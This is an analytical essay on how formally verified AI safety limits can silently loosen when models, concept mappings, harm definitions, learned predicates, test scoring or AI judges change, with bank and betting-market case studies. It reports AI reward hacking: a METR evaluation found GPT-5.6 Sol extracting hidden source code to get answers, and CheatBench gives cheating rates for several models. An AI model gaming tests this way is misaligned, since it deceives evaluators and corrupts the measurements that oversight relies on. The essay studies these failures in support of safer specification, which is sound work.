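De Blanc's criterion gives this translation a mismatch of zero. It gives the reverse translation zero as well, because exchanging the two names changes neither the transitions nor the readings. No other mapping reaches zero, since holding the valve must return each state to itself with certainty. The two best mappings lead to opposite verdicts under the limit of 1 in 1,000:

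| Translation | Mismatch | Leave the valve alone | Switch once, then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is drain, B is houses | 0 | 0 (passes) | 1.6 in 1,000 (fails) |
| A is houses, B is drain | 0 | 1.6 in 1,000 (fails) | 0 (passes) |

A random search would be equally likely to find either one. With the wrong translation, the verifier lets the controller send untreated water to the houses.

A meter on the pipe to the houses would break the tie, because the wrong mapping would then predict flow in an empty pipe. The engineers could also use the fact that the valve points to the drain while the learned model is in state A, but the criterion has no term for such facts, and de Blanc deliberately makes the labels of states irrelevant. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes how labels help people communicate a concept such as "red". People must agree on which examples the word refers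 to and which word applies to a given example. Here, one agreed example of "drain" would be enough to identify the right mapping.

Examples cannot help if the new model no longer distinguishes the two old states. Suppose it has a single state, "water leaving the reserve tank". The criterion then splits this state evenly between the two old ones, so the translated risk is the average of 1.6 and 0, or 0.8 in 1,000, and a policy of pointing the valve at the houses all year passes. A more cautious translation would give the merged state the worst score of any old state it might represent, which is the idea behind sound abstractions in formal methods. The risk would then stay at 1.6 in 1,000, and the policy would still fail.

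### New things that an old term might cover

A finer model also raises questions that could not arise in the old one. Suppose the new water model adds three kinds of user: dialysis patients, households supplied by tanker, and farm workers who drink from irrigation taps. Each may or may not count as consumers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to extend the definition of "consumer". All eight agree with the old definition on every case the old model could represent.

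In an invented example, the current controller's yearly probability of harming someone is 0.7 in 1,000 for ordinary households, 0.4 for dialysis patients, 0.2 for tanker households and 0.15 for farm workers. These probabilities are low enough that their sum is a good approximation of the probability of harming someone in any group.

| New users who count as consumers | Harm per 1,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
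| None | 0.70 | passes |
| Farm workers | 0.85 | passes |
| Tanker households | 0.90 | passes |
| Tanker households and farm workers | 1.05 | fails |
| Dialysis patients | 1.10 | fails |
| Dialysis patients and farm workers | 1.25 | fails |
| Dialysis patients and tanker households | 1.30 | fails |
| All three | 1.45 | fails |

More data about the old cases cannot settle the choice. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) treats matching a model's concepts to human ones as Bayesian inference, with concepts that people have labelled as the evidence. If all the labels come from the old model's cases, each of the eight extensions predicts them equally well, so adding more of these labels does not change the extensions' relative probabilities.

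In practice, a default often determines whether a new kind of user counts as a consumer. A programmer might store the consumers in a list and treat anyone who isn't on it as a non-consumer. Every new kind of user is then excluded without anyone having considered whether they should be, and the controller passes at 0.70.

This default can also take protection away from people who had it. The old model counted a dialysis patient living at home as an ordinary member of a household. Suppose a heavier dose scored 1.05 in 1,000 in the old model, and 0.1 of that came from such patients. Once the new model lists them separately and the default excludes them, the heavier dose scores 0.95 and passes. The new definition of "consumer" still agrees with the old one on every old category, but it covers fewer people. If farm workers were never in the old model, excluding them removes no protection they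 had, but it leaves a known risk outside the limit.

The opposite default counts every new kind of user as a consumer. This can only raise the computed harm, so it permits the fewest policies of the eight extensions. It could be absurdly strict if the new model also listed cattle and garden ponds as users. Including every new case is also cautious only for terms that describe whom to protect. If the safety text allowed a low dose "in an emergency", counting every unfamiliar event as an emergency would loosen the constraint. A default that works for both protections and exceptions is to leave the new case undefined and have verification fail until somebody decides whether the term covers it.

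Such decisions involve values. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an AI that is meant to make as much diamond as possible and learns about carbon atoms before it learns about nuclei. It then discovers carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts depends on why people wanted diamonds. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once people know the parts of a mind. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts implicitly answers the question. Similarly, the engineer who fills in the list of consumers decides whether the limit protects farm workers.

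### Finding human concepts in a learned model

Engineers may also be unable to see what the new model represents, because a learned model may consist of millions of numbers, none of which has a label such as "household". The *ontology identification problem* is the problem of finding human concepts in such a model, so that a goal or specification can refer to them. Arbital separates two sources of difficulty, using diamonds as an example. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know this but not know how the model represents it.

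According to Arbital, the second difficulty is likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of computing is enough to change the representation. Routine retraining could change a water model's representation in this way.

Keeping the old categories permanently does not avoid the problem. Arbital describes an idealised agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its best explanation is a giant computer made of classical atoms that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation. Similarly, in a water model that can represent only households and pipes, water taken by tankers might appear as a leak.

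De Blanc considers defining the goal entirely by sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them. For instance, a controller could meet a minimum reading on the chlorine meter by dosing only the water next to the meter.

A commenter on the Arbital page thinks that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, because it tempts people to write the goal by hand in one particular ontology, which the commenter says everyone agrees is a dead end. If the AI learned what a "programmer" is from experience, the same learning process could find programmers again under a new physical theory. The page does not resolve this objection, which is plausible for ordinary cases. But the learning process would still have to classify the cases that the old examples left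 open, such as the three new kinds of water user.

### Whether identification can be automated

The Alignment Forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that no automatic method could do this safely from a limited set of examples. Its standard question is whether a diamond is still in a vault, which people can answer reliably in a set of easy cases. The method receives those answers and a predictive model's internal computations, and must produce a *reporter* that answers yes or no. The reporter must be *conservative*, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, and *helpful*, meaning it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

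The argument is that a conservative reporter is always right when it answers yes, so people can add the new cases to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictive model if necessary. A collection of conservative reporters is itself conservative. If the method keeps finding helpful reporters, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

Some of those cases will be so unfamiliar that people would first have to adjust their concepts, and how they do so depends on their goals. In the post's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, they could sensibly have extended the distinction in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. An automatic method would need to know such purposes to extend concepts correctly, but its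 training data contained only answers to factual questions. The post concludes that safe identification from a limited set of easy cases is impossible, though it concedes that it has no formal proof. It also does not show that the repeated process would ever reach its end point.

Several replies accept that the process can be repeated but deny that it has to cover every case. The method could answer "ambiguous" when a concept no longer fits, and a planner could choose plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. One reply adds that the argument changes which cases it means, from those with an objective answer to those whose answer depends on human values. These replies are largely convincing when applied to a safety verifier, because it can treat "ambiguous" as a failure instead of having to answer the hard cases.

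The method would still have to recognise that a case is ambiguous, which can require knowledge of what people value. In the discussion, a defender of the argument imagines robotic surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy but starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. The same change to a diamond would not matter to anyone. Learning that moving and rotating objects is harmless gives the method no obvious basis for treating mirroring differently for dogs and diamonds. Refusing to judge any unusual plan would be safer but would also rule out many useful ones.

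More recent work requires less than a complete translation. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how to learn what people value from their judgements of an AI's behaviour when they can be mistaken about what they see. In an early experiment that they cite, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the AI's developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could interpret the evaluators' approval as approval of grasping the ball, not of hovering in front of it.

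Lang and Forré represent a person's ontology as a function that gives the strength of each feature in a course of events. The person's overall judgement is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes the feature. Nobody has a list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough if a linear translation turns its features into the human ones and agrees with what people believe about their observations. Developers don't need to know the translation, only that one exists. They can recover the values uniquely only if the substitute is also *complete*, which holds if the beliefs it assigns to people cover all combinations of features that can occur.

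The completeness condition fails easily. Suppose low chlorine and bad taste occurred together in every case people have judged. We can learn from their judgements how much they dislike the combination, but not how much each feature contributes. A policy that lowers chlorine without affecting the taste could then receive almost any score. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, because researchers have found linear mappings from the internal states of language models to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiment testing it.

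A shared modelling language could make translations easier to write down. Ammann wants ARIA's toolkit to rest on a "meta-ontology", a common foundation in which people can express and combine many specialised modelling languages. People could use it to express both the old and new water models and write an explicit mapping between them, but the meta-ontology would not determine which mapping is right.

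### Concepts that survive a change of model

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives good reasons to think that many concepts carry over: babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and different networks tend to arrive at similar internal representations. It then proves that a concept is guaranteed to carry over under certain conditions.

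Their theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model uses hidden quantities, called latents, to explain why the two parts are related. A latent in the first model is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

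Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are water samples from opposite ends of a main, and the latent is which of two disinfectants the waterworks is using. Either sample reveals the disinfectant. If nothing else links the samples, then once the disinfectant is known, one sample gives no further information about the other. Any other model that fully explains why the samples agree must therefore include which disinfectant is in use, because that information could not reach both ends of the main any other way.

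Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other model can use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its latent, so a concept that is guaranteed to be recoverable from every such model must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In their example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Given the second batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

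The theorem gives engineers reason to expect that terms such as "temperature" will still have a counterpart in a better model. However, natural latents do not always exist. The two models also have to make the same predictions about the observables in question, but people often adopt a new model because it predicts something differently. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that people still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

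It offers much less for terms such as "consumer". Water samples can't show whether the limit on harm is meant to protect farm workers, so the boundary of "consumer" fails the redundancy condition. A learned model may not even distinguish the groups. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to judge any division of experience into concepts by how much redundant description it adds. By that standard, a town with only six dialysis patients might not justify a separate category for them, although they are among those a change in the water could harm most.

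## Changes to the definitions of the specification's terms

Changing a definition can loosen a limit even if the model still predicts the same events and represents the same things. Suppose a model of the water works predicts that a weak dose will give forty people stomach cramps for a day. Whether the controller has harmed forty people or nobody depends on what "harm" means. That meaning might come from a number stored in the model, a trained neural network or a rule for scoring test results, and people can change any of these without editing the safety text. At least one AI company has redefined a security standard while its commitment to meet that standard stayed in force.

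### A number inside the definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm in Appendix A of their paper, as a starting point. It builds on the account that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern gave in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Their causal model consists of variables and of equations that work out each variable from its causes. They add a utility between 0 and 1 for every outcome, which measures how good it is for the person concerned, and a *default utility* *d*, which stands for the normal or expected level. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

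1. The utility of the outcome is below *d*.
2. Another action was possible, and choosing the actual one instead caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose a consumer ends up with an outcome worth 0.6, and a different dose would have led to one worth 0.8, so the second condition holds. If *d* is 0.7, the first condition holds too, and the controller has harmed the consumer. Lowering *d* to 0.5 makes the first condition fail, so the definition no longer counts the outcome as harm, although the consumer is just as ill.

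Beckers and colleagues include the default to separate harming people from merely failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than he could have been. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is to receive one, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same act with the same utilities is harmless. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They give no general method for choosing the default, because many factors are relevant and reasonable people can disagree. That works well when two parties argue about a past event and each has to defend a default. In a verified limit, however, the default is another number "given as part of the model", as Dalrymple and colleagues put it.

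Lowering *d* can only loosen a limit on harm, because *d* occurs only in the first condition. Some outcomes stop counting as harm, and none start to. The default may also depend on the context, so engineers could lower it only for droughts, or only for one district. They might also lower it by accident. If they define "normal" as the average of the past five years, bad service during those years lowers the default. For example, if cloudy water has pulled the average down from 0.7 to 0.55, an outcome of 0.6 no longer counts as harm.

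The definition of "caused" in the second condition can change too. Appendix A uses a simplified test, under which an action caused an outcome if a different action would have led to a different outcome. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, which allows some facts of the actual case to be held fixed. In their example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Under the simple test, the drone did not cause the deaths, since the refugees would have died anyway. Under the broader test, the fact that the rebels killed nobody can be held fixed, in which case the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them. Any action that counts as a cause under the simple test also counts under the broader one, so switching from the broader test to the simple one can only loosen the limit.

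The list of possible actions matters as well. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car in its lane, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Beckers and colleagues address such cases by defining *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. If the model includes only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing, the car has harmed Bob but not strictly harmed him. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and Bob is right that he would have steered clear, the car has strictly harmed him. A manufacturer that promised to limit strict harm could therefore keep its promise by leaving the alert out of the model.

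Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with that of a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. Under this definition, a doctor who followed clinical guidelines would not have harmed a patient who had a rare and severe allergic reaction to the drug. Engineers at the water works could make the night-time cut the default action by making it the standard schedule, and its probability of harm would then drop to zero by definition. Richens and colleagues object that a default utility gives false positives, where an action causes a below-default outcome but does not seem harmful. Both objections have some merit, so engineers could switch between the definitions for defensible reasons and loosen the limit by doing so.

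### Terms that a neural network defines

Nobody can write down in pixels what a stop sign looks like. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore put a second neural network into the specification. If *f* steers the car and *g* detects stop signs, the rule for every camera image *x* is:

if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow such *learned predicates*. If the approach works, they rank specifications that use these predicates above hand-written rules that cover a few limited properties.

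For the verifier, a stop sign is whatever *g* detects. If a retrained *g* misses signs with snow on them, the rule no longer requires the car to brake for those signs, and the verifier correctly certifies a car that drives past them. If *g* never detected a stop sign, every car would pass. Xie and colleagues also propose using networks to recognise realistic images, so that the verifier can ignore the rest. If such a network begins to classify snowy images as unrealistic, the guarantee no longer covers them.

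Xie and colleagues advise developers to train *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably to use a different architecture. If both networks learned from the same snowless images, *f* might fail to brake in exactly the cases that *g* fails to detect. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks, so that developers would not control the definition. Someone would still have to record which network the rule refers to. In the specification language of *Vehicle* (2024), a verification tool, users declare an external network only by its type, for example that it takes an image and returns yes or no, so the same text would also fit a retrained network of that type.

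A small change in a learned predicate can reverse a verdict. Suppose a network gives each simulated episode at the water works a harm score between 0 and 1 and flags episodes that score at least 0.5 as harmful. The specification allows at most 1 flag per 1,000 episodes. The network flags 12 of 10,000 episodes, or 1.2 per 1,000, so the controller fails. If the engineers raise the cut-off to 0.6 and the network now flags only 7 of the same episodes, the rate is 0.7 per 1,000 and the controller passes, even though nothing that happens in the episodes has changed.

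Raising the cut-off can only remove flags, but retraining can remove some and add others. Suppose the new network drops 7 of the old flags and adds 2, which also leaves 7. The two networks agree on 9,991 of the 10,000 episodes, or 99.91%, so a routine comparison would treat them as equivalent. But with a limit of 1 in 1,000, the 9 episodes on which they differ are enough to change the verdict. Comparing the networks on episodes that people have already judged harmful would be more informative than the overall rate of agreement.

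A careful verifier would not accept 7 flags in 10,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 1.3 per 1,000. Only 4 flags or fewer would bring that limit below 1 per 1,000. Checking the confidence limit guards against luck in the sample but not against redefinition, because a still higher cut-off might reduce the 7 flags to 4.

Some retraining improves the network. If doctors examine the 12 flagged episodes and find 5 false alarms, a network that flags only the other 7 is more accurate. But engineers will have measured that accuracy on the old controller's episodes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can match people's judgements in normal situations and still stop matching them once a system optimises for it, so a search for new controllers will tend to find policies whose harm the network misses.

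### Rules for scoring a test

Some safety rules apply once an AI system reaches a certain test result, so their meaning depends partly on how the test is scored. A common measure of ability is the *50% time horizon* from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes it as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability.

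In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores these runs. The table's last two columns apply two hypothetical safety rules, which require extra safeguards once the estimate reaches 24 or 100 hours.

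| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour rule | 100-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | does not apply | does not apply |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | applies | does not apply |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | applies | applies |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

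In a safety rule, counting cheating as failure is the most lenient of the three options, because it lowers a model's score and a lower score means fewer safeguards. If two systems are equally capable, the one that cheats more will usually get the lower score. The effect could differ greatly between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating is 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. METR says that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so editing the instructions might also move a model across a threshold.

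METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend rather than on Sol's time horizon. Its low-risk verdict on the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had come with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Experts can set aside a number they distrust, but an automatic rule has to use it unless the rule is written to handle such cases. For example, the rule could apply the threshold to the upper end of the confidence interval. The 24-hour rule would then apply to Sol under every scoring method, since even the lowest interval extends to 40 hours. Whether the 100-hour rule applied would still depend on the scoring method.

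Even with an agreed treatment of cheating, other choices affect the result. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people's failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase of that size would raise Sol's horizon from 11.3 hours to between 14.5 and 16.6. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a rule about the speed of progress would be less sensitive to such choices.

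Fithian recalculated the time horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anyone who writes a time-horizon threshold into a rule should therefore expect to revise the scoring method, and some revisions will loosen the rule.

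### The same words with a different judge

Some specifications consist of ordinary sentences, and an AI model judges whether a system's behaviour complies with them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such specifications low, at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. If the operator replaces the judge with a newer model, the new judge may apply the same sentences differently.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI judges differ when applying the same rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as a rule that responses must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model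 disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, one on equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts would change if one judge replaced another. When the five judges split, at least four of the ten possible pairs disagree (four if one judge dissents, six if two do). For a rule that divides the judges in 85% of conversations, replacing one randomly chosen judge with another would therefore change at least 0.85 × 0.4 = 34% of the verdicts on average. A routine upgrade to a newer version of the same model might change fewer. The panel included successive versions of both Qwen and Gemma, but the published figures pool all five judges, so they can't be used to check this.

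He and colleagues also compared each judge's default verdicts with those it gave when told to read a rule narrowly (by its text) or broadly (by its purpose). All five judges leaned towards broad readings overall, but how strongly they did so depended on the model and the rule, and for a few rules most judges preferred the narrow reading. A narrow reading of "harm" might cover only physical injury, while a broad one could include damage to feelings or reputation. Upgrading to a judge that read "harm" more narrowly would loosen every rule against harm at once. The experiment's rules are much vaguer than a limit on chlorine, so its percentages probably overstate the problem for a well-drafted specification.

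He and colleagues tried two remedies that courts use for ambiguous rules. One was to tell all the judges how to read the rules. The researchers wrote twelve reading instructions based on legal principles and tested them on the five most disputed rules, with 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all judges agree and, for yes-or-no verdicts, 1 if they split evenly. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the judges had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped for some rules, but only a few did for others. Narrowing the set of reading strategies can also increase disagreement, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it cannot. For example, if eleven of twelve readers agree and a new restriction leaves only the twelfth and one of the others, the remaining two are evenly split.

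The other remedy was to rewrite rules until the readings converged. A language model proposed revisions, one judge model applied them under all twelve instructions, and the researchers chose versions that produced little disagreement. For a rule that responses must minimise "overall threats to humanity", the average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

However, agreement does not guarantee that the meaning has stayed the same. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision required only that they not "promote or condone" them. (He and colleagues reverse the two versions in their discussion, but their lists of rules show this order.) A neutral account of the slave trade could fail the original and pass the revision, so the revision loosened the rule. Yet most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw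 no substantial shift in meaning.

People also read the same threshold differently. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic set a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

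Newer models and better evidence may explain part of this difference. But the wording, at least as Rodriguez gives it, also allows two readings, and Anthropic could switch between them without changing the text. If progress from every source counts, 1.9 is close enough to 2 that many people would say Anthropic has reached the threshold. If only the AI's contribution counts, the factor is about 1.7, because METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

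### Relying on several definitions

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several safety specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, because an adequate one is hard to write. This could also protect against redefinition. If a policy has to satisfy every specification, loosening a definition in one of them admits only policies that already satisfied the others.

Suppose three networks flag harmful episodes at the water works, and a controller passes only if each network flags at most 10 of 10,000 episodes. For one controller, they flag 12, 11 and 9. If engineers retrain the first network so that it flags only 7, the controller still fails because of the second. If the second had flagged 8 to begin with, retraining the first would have been enough for the controller to pass. Using several definitions therefore protects against a change to one of them, but the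 amount of protection depends on how much the definitions overlap in what they forbid.

An average protects less, as it does with models. The average of 12, 11 and 9 is 10.7, so the controller fails at first. After the retraining the average is 9 and the controller passes, even though the second network still flags more than 10 episodes. Engineers could also make the controller pass without retraining, by giving the networks weights of 10%, 20% and 70%, which lowers the original average to 9.7.

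Using several specifications also adds little protection if their definitions share a source. If all three use the same default utility, a single edit to it loosens all of them. Xie and colleagues' advice to use separate data and architectures would help if developers also applied it between specification networks. Using different suppliers may not be enough, since He and colleagues' judges came from three model families and all tended towards broad readings.

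The specification that blocks a profitable controller will often be the strictest, and somebody will then propose dropping it as an outlier. When a controller must satisfy every specification, dropping one can only loosen the constraint, just as removing a model from the class does. Using several definitions is worthwhile if they are independent and the controller must satisfy all of them, but the list of specifications then needs as much protection as the safety text.

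## Cases in which a limit stayed in force while its meaning changed

The three cases in this section show what people have done when a rule stayed in place but the model, interpretation or definition it depended on could change. None involved a formally verified AI system, so they cannot show how often verified constraints loosen in practice. The bank JPMorgan Chase had a numerical limit on a computed risk, so its case is the closest to a change of world model. The betting site Polymarket had a written condition that outsiders interpreted by voting. Anthropic changed a definition in its own safety policy by following the policy's procedure.

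### A new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 it also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank set limits on *value at risk* (VaR), here the one-day loss that a portfolio should stay within on 95 of 100 trading days. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from emails and internal records. The bank's management task force gave its own account in a January 2013 report.

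In mid-January the office exceeded its own limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, agreed to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The email asking for their approval mentioned that the office was about to introduce a new VaR model, which would cut the office's VaR by an estimated 44%, to $57 million. When the new model came into use on 27 January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which brought it back within its limit even though it hadn't sold anything.

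In a simplified example, if a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80 million, its 95% VaR is 1.645 × 80, or about $132 million. If a new model puts the standard deviation at $40 million, the VaR falls to about $66 million. The office could then hold a portfolio twice as large without exceeding the same limit.

Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. The new model needed the relative change in certain rates from one day to the next. Its developer meant to divide the difference between the two rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not establish by how much, or whether the error affected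 every instrument. The error may not explain the whole reduction, because people at the office wanted a model that gave lower figures and may have intended some of it.

The bank's Model Review Group, a unit of specialists outside the office, approved the model at the end of January. The task force found the group's review inadequate. The developer had never built a VaR model, and the model had undergone little testing against past results. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's finding that the model ran through a series of spreadsheets, with data copied by hand from one to the next. The reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it did not.

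The developer also reported to a trader whose positions the model measured. On 23 January, while the office was over its limit, that trader emailed him to keep pressing the people validating the model. An engineer at the water works would be in a similar position if the manager responsible for the chlorine budget supervised the work on the river model.

The office argued that the old model had been too conservative and that the new one was more accurate and better suited to incoming capital rules. Models can overstate risk, and banks need to be able to correct them when they do. But the need for the new model became urgent only when the old one showed a breach, and the subcommittee concluded that the bank had played down the portfolio's risk by raising limits and changing models when it should have reduced its positions.

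The public learned of the positions in April 2012, when newspapers reported that a trader in London, whom rivals called the "London Whale", was moving whole markets. The change of model was harder to see. In its April results, JPMorgan gave the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million. On 10 May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. That day, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank also disclosed a trading loss of about $2 billion and stated that its disclosure controls were effective. The loss grew to at least $6.2 billion by the subcommittee's count.

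The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, could have noticed sooner, because it had received routine notices of both the January breaches and the new model. The subcommittee criticised it for not questioning a model that lowered the measured risk so sharply.

It is less certain that the old model would have prevented the loss. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012, and the new model removed one obstacle to that growth. But the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April, and trading continued. Another of the bank's risk measures projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the actual loss, but a senior risk manager at the office dismissed the projection as "garbage". People who ignored that many breaches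 might well have ignored a few more under the old VaR model, though with the new one they did not have to ignore breaches in the measure that went to the chief executive.

In its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012), JPMorgan Chase described the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor, and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. So the bank did not attribute the failure to the model alone.

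### A disputed bet on Polymarket

On Polymarket, people use cryptocurrency to bet on future events. A "yes" share in a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. In early 2025, one contract was on whether Ukraine would make a deal by the end of March to give the United States access to its minerals. This was a condition for a payout, not a safety limit, but it depended on interpretation in the same way. The text stayed fixed while somebody else decided what satisfied it.

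For disputed contracts, that somebody is UMA, a system separate from Polymarket. UMA is an *oracle*, which in this context means a service that supplies facts about the outside world to software that cannot observe them. It works in steps:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit.
2. If nobody objects within a set time, the outcome stands. Anyone who objects also has to put down a deposit.
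3. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote on the answer. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens that the voter has committed.
4. Those who voted with the majority earn a reward, and those who voted against it lose a small part of their stake.

CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that the contract settled as "yes" on 25 March 2025, although nobody had confirmed a deal. The two governments did not sign a minerals agreement until 30 April, a month after the deadline. The $7 million in the headline is the amount traded in the contract. Since the same shares can change hands many times, the holders of "no" shares probably lost much less than that in total, though each lost everything they had paid for those shares.

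Many users blamed a "whale", a person with enough tokens to influence the vote. The crypto news service Wu Blockchain reported that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, or a quarter of all the votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names the account BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". The two reports may describe different voters or give different estimates of the same voter's holdings.

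If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, there were about 20 million votes, and 1.3 million tokens were about 6.5% of them. Neither share could have decided the outcome alone. Even if a simple majority was enough, a holder with 25% needed a third of the remaining votes, and a holder with 6.5% needed about 47% of them. A large holder could have made the difference in a close vote, but many other people must also have voted "yes".

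Proving manipulation would require showing that the large holder voted "yes" while believing the answer was "no", presumably for gain. The obvious evidence would be a large bet on "yes" in the same contract. The article about BornTooLate.eth calls the vote an attack but reports that none of the participants seems to have made much money from it. The accusation is therefore unproved, though the voter might have had other motives or hidden bets.

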